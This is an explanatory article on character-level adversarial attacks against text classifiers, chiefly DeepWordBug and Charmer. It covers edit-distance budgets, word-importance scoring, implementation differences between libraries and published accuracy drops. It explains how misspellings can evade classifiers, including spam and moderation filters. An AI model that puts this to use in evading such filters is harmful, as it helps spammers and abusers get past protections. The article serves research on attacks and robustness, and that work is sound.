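# Character-level adversarial attacks on text classifiers under an edit-distance limit

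## What is a character-level attack, and how is its size measured?

A character-level attack misspells a few words of a text so that a text classifier mislabels it but a person can still read it. A text classifier is a model that gives a text one label from a fixed set, such as a topic, a star rating, or "spam" or "not spam". Spam filters and comment-moderation systems work this way, and spammers have a reason to look for spellings that get past them.

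A sentiment classifier correctly labels the one-sentence film review "it 's a charming and often affecting journey" as positive. DeepWordBug, the best-known character-level attack, changes the label to negative by rewriting the sentence as "it 's a Wcharming and otfen affceting journey". Charmer, a later attack, gets the same result by changing only "charming" to "%harming". Both rewritings appear in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Charmer. Charmer can also change a label from negative to positive, as it does when it inserts one letter into "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" to make "unflinchingly ableak and desperate".

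Each altered sentence is an adversarial example, an input that lies within a small permitted distance of a correctly labelled original but receives a different label. The idea comes from work on images. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), who introduced DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, start from the image version, which adds a change Δx of size less than ε to an input x and looks for a case where the classifier's answers for x and x + Δx differ. For an image, the size of Δx can be calculated from pixel values. Sentences can't be subtracted from each other, so the size of a change to text is usually measured by edit distance. The formal definition doesn't include a reader's understanding of the text. Using edit distance to preserve meaning therefore relies on the assumption that a small change leaves the meaning intact,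 which can fail after a single edit ("not" becomes "now").

Attacks differ in what the attacker can see. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model, including its parameters. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit texts and see the outputs. Gao and colleagues give the example of Google's Perspective API, an online service that rates how toxic a message is. Anyone can query it, but the model stays on Google's servers. Most black-box attacks in this literature need the score for each class, not just the predicted label, because they measure an edit's effect by how much it changes the score, often long before the label changes.

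Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes, but with ten topics, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of nine labels and a targeted attack with only one. DeepWordBug is untargeted. The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In these terms, the choice of target is a goal, black-box access is a level of knowledge, and a limit on the number of edits is a restriction on capability.

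A token is the unit of text a model reads, which may be a word, a piece of a word, a character or a byte, depending on the model. The edit distance is counted in characters whatever the tokens are. Changing one letter of "charming" is therefore always one edit, but it changes one token out of eight in a model that reads characters and replaces the token for the entire word in a model that reads whole words.

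### Counting edits

Levenshtein distance is the least number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965 for error-correcting codes. There are infinitely many ways to edit one text into another, so the distance can't be found by checking them all. Instead, a recursion computes it by reducing the problem to shorter texts.

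Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i characters of the original and the first j characters of the altered text. Then:

- D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Against an empty text, the only thing to do is delete everything or insert everything.
- If the i-th character of the original equals the j-th character of the altered text, D(i, j) = D(i−1, j−1). A match costs nothing.
- Otherwise D(i, j) = 1 + the smallest of D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j) and D(i, j−1). These correspond to a substitution, a deletion and an insertion.

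Abad Rocamora and colleagues strip characters from the front of the texts instead of the back, which gives the same distance. Here is the full table for "Team" and "Taem", with the beginnings of the original word down the side and those of the altered word along the top.

| | (empty) | T | Ta | Tae | Taem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Te | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
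| Tea | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Team | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first row and first column follow from the first rule. For "Te" against "Ta", the last letters differ. The neighbouring cells hold 0 diagonally up to the left, 1 above and 1 to the left, so the entry is 1 plus the smallest of these, or 1 + 0 = 1. For "Te" against "Tae", the last letters match, so the entry copies the 1 diagonally above it. The bottom right cell holds the answer, which is 2, copied from "Tea" against "Tae" because the final m's match.

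A swap of neighbouring letters, such as "Taem" for "Team", therefore has a distance of 2. It takes two edits, either substituting a for e and e for a, or deleting the e and inserting it one place later. Gao and colleagues also list three misspellings of "Team" that have a distance of 1, which are "Texm" (a substitution), "Tem" (a deletion) and "Tezam" (an insertion). A variant, Damerau–Levenshtein distance, counts a swap of neighbours as 1, but Gao and colleagues use plain Levenshtein distance. The largest distance an attack may use is its edit budget. Under plain Levenshtein distance, a budget of 30 allows thirty substitutions but only fifteen swaps.

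By this count, DeepWordBug's version of the film review is at distance 5 from the original, because the inserted W counts as 1 and each of the two swaps counts as 2. Charmer's version is at distance 1. All characters count equally, so replacing "c" with "%" counts the same as replacing it with "k", and adding a space counts the same as adding a letter.

### The attacker's problem

Suppose the attacker has a text S with the correct label y, and a classifier f that returns a score for each class. A loss function L turns those scores into one number that rises as the classifier does worse on the correct label. The attacker then wants to

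maximise L(f(S′), y) over all texts S′ with d(S, S′) ≤ k,

where d is Levenshtein distance and k is the edit budget (Gao and colleagues write ε for it). Any S′ in that set with a label other than y is an adversarial example. If the set contains none, the classifier is k-robust at S.

Attacks can use different losses. Abad Rocamora and colleagues subtract the correct class's score from the highest score among the wrong classes, so the loss is negative while the classifier is right and reaches zero where the label can change. A simpler loss is 1 minus the probability of the correct label, but it isn't always enough to tell whether the attack has succeeded. If the correct label has a probability of 0.4, the classifier is wrong when there are two classes, but right when there are three and the other two have 0.3 each. The choice may matter little in practice. *Don't Search for a Search Method*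 (2021) compared the simpler loss with a margin loss on log probabilities, using word-replacement attacks on BERT classifiers, and found no difference between them.

*TextAttack* (2020), which presents a software library for building such attacks, splits every attack into four parts: a goal function that decides whether the attack has succeeded, constraints that define which altered texts are acceptable, a transformation that generates candidates, and a search method that picks among them. An edit budget is one possible constraint. If two attacks differ in both constraints and search, a higher success rate for one is hard to interpret, because looser constraints produce more successes even if the search is no better. For example, TextFooler and the older GeneticAttack both replace words with synonyms, but their reported success rates were quite different, and TextFooler seemed to have the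 better search. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) ran GeneticAttack's search under TextFooler's constraints and traced the improvement to TextFooler's more lenient application of its constraints. The success rate of a character-level attack is likewise hard to interpret unless the edit limit k is reported with it.

On images, the standard tool for solving this maximisation is the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when each pixel value changes slightly. The attacker repeatedly moves all the pixels a small step along the gradient. Characters can't be changed by small amounts, because there is nothing between "c" and "%". In the black-box setting, the attacker couldn't compute a gradient anyway, having no access to the parameters.

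A white-box attacker can partly get around this. The model turns every token into an embedding, a list of real numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a step along the gradient usually ends at a point that matches no token, and moving to the nearest real token can put a completely irrelevant word into the sentence, as Gao and colleagues point out about an earlier attack. Character edits are also harder to handle when a model reads pieces of words, because changing one letter can change how the word splits and even the number of embeddings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried a different relaxation, in which they used the gradient to adjust the weights in a blend of many candidate sentences, then kept the sentence with the largest weight. This ran faster than Charmer's direct search but succeeded less often on all five datasets where they compared the two.

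### Why not try every text?

The set of permitted texts is finite, so in principle an attacker could run the classifier on all of them. For a single edit this is nearly realistic. Abad Rocamora and colleagues count the candidates by writing the text with an empty slot before, between and after its characters. "Hello" becomes

_ H _ e _ l _ l _ o _

with 11 positions, and a text of n characters has 2n + 1. Every single edit now amounts to choosing a position and deciding what to put there, either one of the letters of the alphabet or nothing. A letter in an empty slot is an insertion, a letter over another letter is a substitution, and nothing over a letter is a deletion. The number of texts within one edit is therefore at most

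(alphabet size + 1) × (2 × length + 1).

For 100 characters and 26 letters that is 27 × 201 = 5,427.

The figure is an upper bound because some edits produce the same text. Deleting either l from "Hello" gives "Helo", and putting nothing into an empty slot gives back the original. For a text of 100 characters without double letters, removing duplicates leaves 5,127 distinct texts, including the original, so the bound is fairly tight. It can be much larger for realistic texts. News items in AG-News, a common test set for topic classification, have up to 844 characters, and at that length the bound is 45,603 even with 26 letters and no capitals, digits or punctuation. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, likewise estimate that checking every single-character replacement takes up to tens of thousands of model runs.

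With more edits the enumeration becomes hopeless. Every text within one edit has thousands of neighbours of its own, and the general bound for k edits is

[(alphabet size + 1) × (2 × (length + k) − 1)]^k.

For the same 100-character text and 26-letter alphabet, this comes to about 30 million candidates for two edits, 170 billion for three and 5.7 × 10^18 for five. At a thousand texts per second, trying every candidate would take a little over eight hours for two edits and more than five years for three.

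The upper bound is too high because it counts two edits in different places once for each order in which the attacker could make them. But a lower bound from the same work shows that the number of possible texts does grow exponentially with k. By putting up to k letters in front of the original, an attacker can produce 1 + a + a² + … + a^k different texts, where a is the number of letters in the alphabet. With 26 letters, that is about 12.4 million texts for k = 5 and more than 10^42 for k = 30, the budget in the main DeepWordBug experiments.

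Practical attacks therefore search only a tiny part of the set. DeepWordBug first estimates which words matter most to the prediction and then misspells them, while Charmer makes the best single edit it can find and then looks for the next. Neither is guaranteed to find the maximum. One adversarial example proves that a classifier is not k-robust at a text, but a failed attack does not prove that it is, since the attack may not have tried an altered text that would have worked. A classifier's accuracy under a given attack is thus an upper limit on its accuracy under the best possible attack.

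### Three ways to report the damage

Papers report an attack's strength in three ways that are easy to confuse. For example, a classifier labels 80 of 100 test texts correctly. An attack targets only those 80 and finds a wrongly labelled version for 60 of them.

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 test texts correctly before an attack and 20 afterwards. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts still labelled correctly, here 20%. Relative decrease is the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, here (80 − 20) / 80 = 75%. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct texts for which the attack finds a wrongly labelled version, here 60 / 80 = 75%.

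The last two must agree as long as the attack leaves the misclassified texts unchanged. Suppose instead that it alters all 100 texts. A random misspelling can then change a wrong label to the right one. Suppose this happens to five texts.

| | Alters only the 80 correct texts | Alters all 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 80 | 80 |
| Changed from correct to wrong | 60 | 60 |
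| Changed from wrong to correct | 0 | 5 |
| Correct after the attack | 20 | 25 |
| Accuracy under attack | 20% | 25% |
| Relative decrease | 75% | 68.75% |
| Attack success rate | 75% | 75% |

Suppose a classifier labels c texts correctly before an attack. If the attack makes b of those labels wrong and r initially wrong labels correct, the relative decrease in accuracy is (b − r) / c and the attack success rate is b / c. The two are equal only when r is zero.

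The stopping rule can also make them differ. Charmer stops as soon as the label is wrong. DeepWordBug's published algorithm has no such check and keeps altering words until the budget is used up. A label may change after four edits and change back after ten. If that happens to three of the 60 texts in the left-hand column, accuracy measured on the final versions is 23% and the relative decrease is 71.25%. But the attack produced a wrongly labelled version of all 60 texts along the way, so an attacker who had watched the labels could claim 75%.

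Gao and colleagues report accuracy under attack together with relative decrease, which they call "decrease". Their headline figure, an average decrease of 68% for a word-level model, is therefore a proportion of the original accuracy, not a fall of 68 percentage points. On AG's News, their attack reduced that model's accuracy from 90.5% to 21.3%, a fall of 69 points and a relative decrease of 76%. On Amazon reviews with five star ratings, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 17.0%. This is a fall of only 45 points, but the relative decrease is 72.5%, almost the same as for AG's News.

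Attack success rate can also be misleading, because it ignores how accurate the classifier was before the attack. On a test set split evenly between two labels, a classifier that gives every text the same label is right half the time, and no misspelling can change its answer, so its attack success rate is 0%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues make this point about a defended model that had looked fairly resistant to their attack but was less than 50% accurate on unaltered texts.

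## How does DeepWordBug choose and alter words?

DeepWordBug ranks the words of a text once, by how much each contributes to the classifier's decision. It then misspells them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until it reaches the edit-distance limit.

DeepWordBug ranks words by an importance score, which the attacker calculates from the classifier's outputs alone, without knowing the model's parameters. Gao and colleagues proposed four such scores, designed to reflect a word's real influence on the prediction and to take little computation.

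### The four importance scores

Let the text be a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let F be the classifier's score for the correct label. For a word-level model, the tokens are words.

The Replace-1 score compares the full text with a copy in which one word is missing:

R1S(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, unknown, xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)

The attacker changes a word, queries the classifier again and measures the difference in its output. This substitutes for the gradient, which a black-box attacker can't compute. To compare words fairly, Gao and colleagues always use the unknown token as the replacement. A word-level model uses this token to represent every word outside its vocabulary. An attacker who can submit only ordinary text could type a nonsense string instead.

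The other scores suit models that read in order. The word-level model in the 2018 experiments was an LSTM, a network that takes in a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Temporal Head score measures how much F changes when the model reads one more word:

THS(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) − F(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The Temporal Tail score does the same from the other end, comparing the rest of the text with and without the word at its start:

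TTS(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)

The Combined score adds the two, with a weight λ that the attacker sets:

CS(xᵢ) = THS(xᵢ) + λ × TTS(xᵢ)

Gao and colleagues point out that a recurrent network can compute all the Temporal Head scores in a single pass. But this requires the network's output after each word, and an online service normally returns only the result for the whole text, so an outside attacker has to submit each prefix of the text as a separate query.

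### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels the six-word review "never dull and often very funny" positive with a score of 0.95. There are only two labels, so the label changes when the positive score falls below 0.5. An empty text gets a positive score of 0.50. All the class scores in this example are invented.

| Word | F with the word replaced | Replace-1 | F up to and including the word | Temporal Head | F from the word to the end | Temporal Tail | Combined (λ = 1) |
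|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| dull | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.55 | −0.37 | −0.02 |
| and | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| often | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| very | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| funny | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

For "dull", the Replace-1 score is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The Temporal Head score is the result for "never dull" minus the result for "never", or 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. The Temporal Tail score is the result for "dull and often very funny" minus the result for "and often very funny", or 0.55 − 0.92 = −0.37. With λ = 1, the Temporal Head and Temporal Tail scores add up to −0.02.

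Now give the attack a budget of 2 and let it substitute one letter per word, which pays for two misspelt words.

| Score | First two words in the ranking | Altered review | Positive score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace-1 | never, funny | nevkr dull and often very fuqny | 0.15 | negative |
| Temporal Head | dull, funny | never dupl and often very fuqny | 0.70 | positive |
| Temporal Tail | never, funny | nevkr dull and often very fuqny | 0.15 | negative |
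| Combined | funny, never | nevkr dull and often very fuqny | 0.15 | negative |

Temporal Head fails because it ignores everything after the word it is scoring. When the model has processed only "never", there is no "dull" to negate, so "never" looks mildly negative and ranks last. Temporal Head then attributes to "dull" a change that the two words produce together. It was also the weakest of the four scoring functions on average in the published experiments on the word-level LSTM.

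Temporal Tail has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the words before the one it scores. It scores "dull" without the preceding "never" and rates it as strongly negative, although the word doesn't make the full review more negative. This mistake doesn't affect the attack here, which needs only the top two words, but it would matter in a text where the deciding word depends on an earlier one.

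The Combined score uses the words on both sides of a word, but never considers both sides together. For "dull" it adds two wrong estimates that happen to cancel. The result also depends on λ. At λ = 0.3, the Combined score of "never" drops to 0.02 and that of "dull" rises to about 0.24, so the attack would misspell "funny" and "dull" and fail, as it does with Temporal Head.

Replace-1 is the only one of the four scoring functions that tests a word in its full context, but it underrates a word when another word in the text supports the same label. If a review contains both "hilarious" and "funny", replacing either one alone may barely lower the classifier's confidence, so both get low scores even though replacing both would change the label.

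The unknown token can also be evidence for one class. In the Enron spam data, Gao and colleagues found that 70% of its occurrences were in spam, so replacing any word with it makes an email look more like spam. This probably distorts the words' scores more than their ranking, since every score shifts by a similar amount. But the token's association with spam made the attack better at getting legitimate email classified as spam than at getting spam classified as legitimate, which is what a spammer needs.

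All four methods score each word against the original text and never update the ranking. Suppose the attack in the example uses Replace-1 with a budget of 3. After altering "never" and "funny", it moves on to "dull", the third word in the ranking. But "dull" supported the positive label only because "never" preceded it. With "never" already misspelt, "dull" is the main evidence for a negative label, so misspelling it could raise the classifier's positive score from 0.15 to, say, 0.56, and the larger budget would undo a successful attack.

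### Four ways to misspell a word

Once it has chosen a word, DeepWordBug applies one of four edits. Swapping two neighbouring letters turns "Computer" into "Comptuer", substituting a letter gives "Computnr", deleting one gives "Compter" and inserting one gives "Comnputer". The swap has a Levenshtein distance of 2 and the other three edits have a distance of 1. The attack picks the position and any new letter at random, without searching for the most damaging misspelling.

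The attack doesn't need to choose its edits carefully, because a word-level model replaces any string outside its vocabulary with the unknown token. One misspelling therefore does as much damage as another, unless it happens to be a word in the vocabulary. Gao and colleagues argue that this rarely happens, because very few of the possible spellings are words. There are 26⁷, or about 8 billion, strings of seven letters, while a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words. A random seven-letter string would therefore be a word less than once in 160,000 tries.

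The figure is too optimistic for actual misspellings, which are not random strings. They are one or two edits from a real word, and real words, especially short ones, have other real words nearby. At least four of the 125 possible one-letter substitutions in "never", about 3%, produce another word ("fever", "lever", "sever" and "newer"). Deleting a random letter from "never" produces "ever" one time in five. A smaller vocabulary makes such collisions rarer, since the model treats any word it doesn't know as the unknown token. Most random misspellings of longer words do fall outside the vocabulary, so the argument generally holds, but the calculation with 26⁷ doesn't measure how often it fails.

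An edit can also fail to change anything. A swap that picks the two n's in "funny" leaves the word as it was.

Character-level models have no dictionary, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Against these models, DeepWordBug scores individual characters and replaces the important ones, either with random characters or with a chosen symbol such as a space. In one published example, it alters a news item about a Saudi trial by replacing one letter in "could" and one in "reform" with spaces. The classifier labelled the original "World" with a score of 0.82 and the altered version "Sci/Tech" with 0.81.

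### Does the word matter more than the edit?

Gao and colleagues tested the four edits against a word-level LSTM on AG's News, always choosing the words with the Combined score. The accuracy curves were close together. Swaps did somewhat worse at the same edit distance because each swap adds two to the distance instead of one, so fewer words can be changed. The similarity between the curves fits the dictionary argument, because if every misspelling becomes the unknown token, "Computnr" and "Compter" are the same input to the model.

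The differences between the four kinds of edit were small in DeepWordBug's spelling-correction test, where accuracy was also measured before any correction. The LSTM labelled 88.45% of the texts correctly before the attack. At a limit of 30, its accuracy fell to 12.28% with either substitutions or insertions, 14.06% with deletions and 14.77% with swaps. The identical figures for substitutions and insertions are consistent with the two edits giving the model almost the same inputs. Deletions may be slightly less effective because they produce real words more often.

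The choice of importance score made a much larger difference. With substitution as the edit and a budget of 30, a bidirectional LSTM that started at 90.5% on AG's News ended at the following accuracies:

| How the attack chose words | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Temporal Tail | 21.3% |
| Combined | 24.8% |
| Replace-1 | 36.1% |
| Temporal Head | 42.5% |
| At random | 89.3% |

Results vary by 21 percentage points across the four scoring methods, but by only 2.5 across the four edits. The two tests used slightly different models, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

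The figure for random choice is harder to believe. The AG's News texts in this experiment averaged 41 words, so 30 substitutions can misspell about three quarters of a typical text. Any two selections of 30 words from a 40-word text share at least 20 words, so it is strange that random selection left accuracy almost unchanged while ranked selection reduced it to 21.3%. The random baseline may have altered fewer words than its limit allowed. Whatever the reason, the row is weak evidence for how much the ranking contributes.

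Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) tested ranking more carefully in *Searching for a Search Method*, though with synonyms instead of misspellings. Their attacks on a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews went through the words in a given order and replaced each with the most damaging permitted synonym until the label changed. With each of three sources of synonyms, they varied only the order.

| Order of words | Success, first source | Success, second source | Success, third source |
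|---|---|---|---|
| By effect of the unknown token | 33.2% | 92.3% | 55.3% |
| By effect of deleting the word | 33.7% | 91.9% | 54.3% |
| Random | 29.9% | 72.3% | 53.9% |

The Replace-1 ranking, shown in the first row, beat random order by 20 points with one source of synonyms but by less than 4 points with the other two. Deleting the word worked about as well as replacing it with the unknown token. Random order used fewer queries, an average of 61 against 187 with the first source, because the attacker doesn't have to spend queries ranking the words.

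These attacks could keep going through the whole review, so a poor ranking hurts them less than it would under a tight edit limit. Still, their results suggest that ranking helps less than the 68-point gap between Temporal Tail and random choice on AG's News would imply.

### What the algorithm does not check

DeepWordBug's published algorithm scores every token, sorts the tokens from highest to lowest score, and makes a copy of the text to edit. While the total edit distance is below the limit, it alters the next token on the list and adds the edit distance of that change to the total. When the total reaches the limit, it returns the altered text.

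DeepWordBug queries the classifier only in the scoring step. For a text of n words, Replace-1 needs n + 1 queries, one for the original text and one for each word. Each temporal score also needs n + 1 if the attacker submits the partial texts separately and includes the empty one. The Combined score needs 2n, because the two sets of partial texts share the full text and the empty text. The six-word review therefore takes 7 queries for each of the first three scores and 12 for the Combined score. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text and doesn't depend on the edit budget.

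The attack makes this saving by altering the text without feedback from the classifier. It doesn't detect when a misspelling happens to form a real word or when one edit cancels the effect of another, and it doesn't stop when the label changes. If the first two misspellings are enough to change the label and the budget is 30, the attack still makes 28 more one-letter edits if the text has enough words, so the finished text is often much more damaged than necessary.

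The attack can also exceed its limit, because the loop checks whether the edit count so far is below the limit but not whether the next edit fits. With a limit of 3, a first swap brings the count to 2, so the attack makes a second swap and finishes at 4, turning the review into "nveer dull and often very fnuny". With a limit of 30, swaps alone can't overshoot, because the count rises in steps of 2 and lands exactly on 30. Overshooting requires an odd limit or a mixture of swaps and edits that add only 1.

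A larger discrepancy concerns what the budget counts. The README for the original DeepWordBug code defines the attack's "power" as the number of modified tokens and equates this with edit distance. The two agree for one-letter substitutions, insertions and deletions, but swapping two letters in each of thirty words gives a nominal distance of 60. Some published results may use the looser count of modified words. In the spelling-correction test, Gao and colleagues also tried substituting two letters in each chosen word. If the limit of 30 had counted edits, this attack could have changed only half as many words as the one-letter version and should have been weaker. But it reduced accuracy to 11.90%, slightly below the 12.28% for one letter per word, which suggests that the limit in this test counted words.

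The pseudocode doesn't cover texts with too few words to use up the budget. According to the README, the attack modifies every word in such texts. A power of 6 or more would therefore modify every word of the six-word review.

### The version in the TextAttack library

Many researchers now run DeepWordBug from the TextAttack library instead of the original code. The original code's README directs readers to TextAttack, and Yanjun Qi co-authored both TextAttack and the 2018 DeepWordBug paper. But TextAttack's version was rebuilt from standard parts and differs from the published algorithm at nearly every step.

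| | Published algorithm (2018) | Library version |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Any of the four scores | Replace-1 |
| Edit | One type, fixed beforehand | The most damaging of four candidates |
| Excluded words | None | Stop words |
| Queries | For the ranking only | For the ranking and for every candidate |
| Limit | Running total of edit costs | Levenshtein distance between the whole texts |
| End of the attack | When the budget is spent | At the first wrong label, or when no options remain |

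TextAttack's search code ranks words by replacing them one at a time with an unknown marker and recording the classifier's score. It offers other rankings, such as deletion and random order, but not Temporal Head, Combined or Temporal Tail, which is the strongest of the four scores against the word-level LSTM.

The attack then takes the words in order of importance. For each one, the preset configuration in TextAttack generates a swap, a substitution, a deletion and an insertion, and the search keeps whichever harms the classifier's prediction most. A setting restricts the attack to substitutions, the edit used in most of the original experiments, but the attack still ranks words with Replace-1. Yoo and colleagues calculate that the number of queries for this kind of search grows with the number of words times the number of candidates per word. For a 40-word text in which the attack alters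 eight words, ranking takes about 41 queries and testing the candidates takes up to 32 more. The published algorithm would need only the 41 for ranking.

Feedback after each word changes the outcome in the example. Suppose the four candidates for "never" are "neevr", "nevkr", "ever" and "nevxer". A word-level model maps the three misspellings to the unknown token, so each gets a positive score of 0.58, the value from the ranking step. "Ever" is a real word, and "ever dull and often very funny" might get 0.40. The library's version would choose "ever" and stop, because that single edit changes the predicted label. But the edit also changes the meaning, and a reader might no longer call the review positive. A deletion made without feedback produces "ever" only by chance, while a search that keeps the most damaging candidate selects such a word whenever it lowers the score the most. The attack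 may then count a success where the review's correct label has changed too.

The library's constraints, by contrast, make the attack weaker. They prevent it from altering stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "to". The original attack alters these freely. In one example from Gao and colleagues, an email about a gas pipeline system, "the" becomes "hte" and "to" becomes "tp". The library also forbids altering the same word twice, but the published algorithm never does this either, since it moves down its list without returning to a word.

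The distance limit is 30 in both versions. By default, TextAttack compares each candidate with the original text, not with the previous altered text, and rejects it if the distance is above the limit. The total distance therefore can't exceed 30, and swapping identical letters adds nothing to it. The limit will often have no effect, because TextAttack's search ends as soon as it reaches its goal.

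*TextAttack* reports that its version of DeepWordBug succeeded on 83.4% of texts when attacking an LSTM on AG's News, compared with a reported 72.5% for the original. It changed 19.4% of the words, or about eight in a 41-word text, whereas the published algorithm could misspell thirty under the same edit-distance limit.

The two percentages don't reliably show which attack is stronger, because the library used its own LSTM and the percentages seem to measure different things. The 83.4% is an attack success rate. The reported 72.5% appears to be a relative decrease in accuracy, since it nearly matches the 72.6% that Gao and colleagues give for the Combined score on this dataset. The two measures can differ for an attack that doesn't stop at the first wrong label.

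A later paper that uses the library's version of DeepWordBug is therefore testing an attack with more feedback, fewer edits and a narrower choice of words than the one used in the 2018 experiments. Its results can't directly confirm or contradict the original accuracy figures, even with the same dataset and the same nominal limit of 30.

A third version, in another library of text attacks called OpenAttack, differs more from the published algorithm. It alters at most five words by default and sets no limit on edit distance. Like the published algorithm, it makes all its changes before checking the label, but its default edit is a homoglyph, a different character that looks almost the same, such as a Cyrillic "о" for a Latin "o". This edit was later added to DeepWordBug's original code too, and its README describes it as the best-performing one.

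The OpenAttack code also sorts the temporal scores in the wrong order. It sorts all scores from lowest to highest. This is correct for its default method, which records the classifier's remaining confidence after replacing each word, so the lowest score marks the most important word. For the temporal methods, the code records the size of the change, so the same sorting puts the least important words first.

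## How far did accuracy fall on Yahoo and Yelp data?

With a limit of 30 edits, DeepWordBug cut a word-level model's accuracy on Yahoo! Answers questions from 73.4% to 26.5%. On Yelp reviews, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 20.8% for predicting ratings of one to five stars, and from 95.9% to 34.5% for classifying reviews as positive or negative. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2018, before BERT and similar models became standard for text classification, so the figures don't describe current classifiers.

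### The design of the experiment

Gao and colleagues took seven datasets, including the Yahoo and Yelp data, from a 2015 paper by Zhang, Zhao and LeCun on character-level networks, and added a collection of spam emails from Enron as an eighth.

| | Yahoo! Answers | Yelp Review Full | Yelp Review Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Topic of a question | Star rating | Positive or negative |
| Labels | 10 | 5 | 2 |
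| Training texts | 1,400,000 | 650,000 | 560,000 |
| Test texts | 60,000 | 50,000 | 38,000 |
| Mean length in words | 85.2 | 130.8 | 129.5 |
| Median length in words | 57 | 98 | 101 |

The word-level model was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text forwards and backwards. It had 100 hidden units in each direction and learned its word embeddings from scratch. The character-level model was a nine-layer convolutional neural network (CNN), also taken from the 2015 paper. A CNN applies the same small filters at every position in the text, so it can detect recurring strings of letters without a list of words. On unaltered texts, both models performed about as well as the best published systems of the time.

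In the main comparison, Gao and colleagues only substituted letters and varied how the attack chose its targets, which were words for the LSTM and single characters for the CNN. The budget of 30 is also the highest the released code accepts, according to the README of the *DeepWordBug* repository by Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues. By default, the code attacks 2,560 randomly selected texts, because some of the test sets are very large. If the published figures come from samples of that size, each has a margin of error of nearly 2 percentage points, so a gap of a point or two between methods is weak evidence that one works better.

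### Accuracy before and after

| Model | Dataset | Before | Replace-1 | Temporal Head | Temporal Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Yahoo! Answers | 73.4% | 27.9% | 34.9% | 26.5% | 23.5% |
| LSTM | Yelp Full | 64.7% | 23.4% | 36.6% | 20.8% | 24.4% |
| LSTM | Yelp Polarity | 95.9% | 37.8% | 70.2% | 34.5% | 46.2% |
| CNN | Yahoo! Answers | 71.0% | 30.0% | 56.8% | 35.3% | 36.6% |
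| CNN | Yelp Full | 63.5% | 27.6% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 38.2% |
| CNN | Yelp Polarity | 95.3% | 42.8% | 86.5% | 71.9% | 71.1% |

On both Yelp tasks, Temporal Tail lowered the LSTM's accuracy more than any other score did, but on Yahoo the Combined score lowered it by 3 points more than Temporal Tail. For the CNN, Replace-1 caused the largest drop on all three datasets.

The choice of score matters most on Yelp Polarity. The LSTM's accuracy was 70.2% under Temporal Head and 34.5% under Temporal Tail, with the same budget and kind of edit. The CNN stayed above 70% under every score except Replace-1. An attacker who doesn't know a service's model type would do best to use Replace-1, which is at most 4.4 points behind the best score in any row, so the TextAttack library's use of it looks reasonable.

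### Comparison with guessing

A classifier that picked labels at random would be right 10% of the time on Yahoo, 20% on Yelp Full and 50% on Yelp Polarity. The relative decreases in the LSTM's accuracy are almost the same on all three datasets, but the results look very different when compared with these chance levels. The last column of the table below divides the fall in accuracy by the classifier's original lead over chance.

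| Attack | Dataset | Accuracy under attack | Chance | Relative decrease | Share of lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Temporal Tail | Yahoo! Answers | 26.5% | 10% | 64% | 74% |
| LSTM, Temporal Tail | Yelp Full | 20.8% | 20% | 68% | 98% |
| LSTM, Temporal Tail | Yelp Polarity | 34.5% | 50% | 64% | 134% |
| CNN, Replace-1 | Yahoo! Answers | 30.0% | 10% | 58% | 67% |
| CNN, Replace-1 | Yelp Full | 27.6% | 20% | 57% | 83% |
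| CNN, Replace-1 | Yelp Polarity | 42.8% | 50% | 55% | 116% |

On Yahoo, the attacked LSTM still classifies more than 25% of texts correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten topics. On Yelp Full, its accuracy is about the same as random guessing. On Yelp Polarity, both models fall below the 50% expected from random guessing, by far too much to be sampling error, even with only 2,560 texts.

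Accuracy on Yelp Full counts all wrong ratings equally, so predicting four stars for a five-star review is as much an error as predicting one star. The LSTM already gave the wrong rating to 35% of reviews before the attack, and many of those ratings were probably close to the correct one. An accuracy of 20.8% after the attack doesn't show how far the attack typically moved a rating, and it doesn't mean that the ratings had become random.

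### Why a result below 50% means reversed labels

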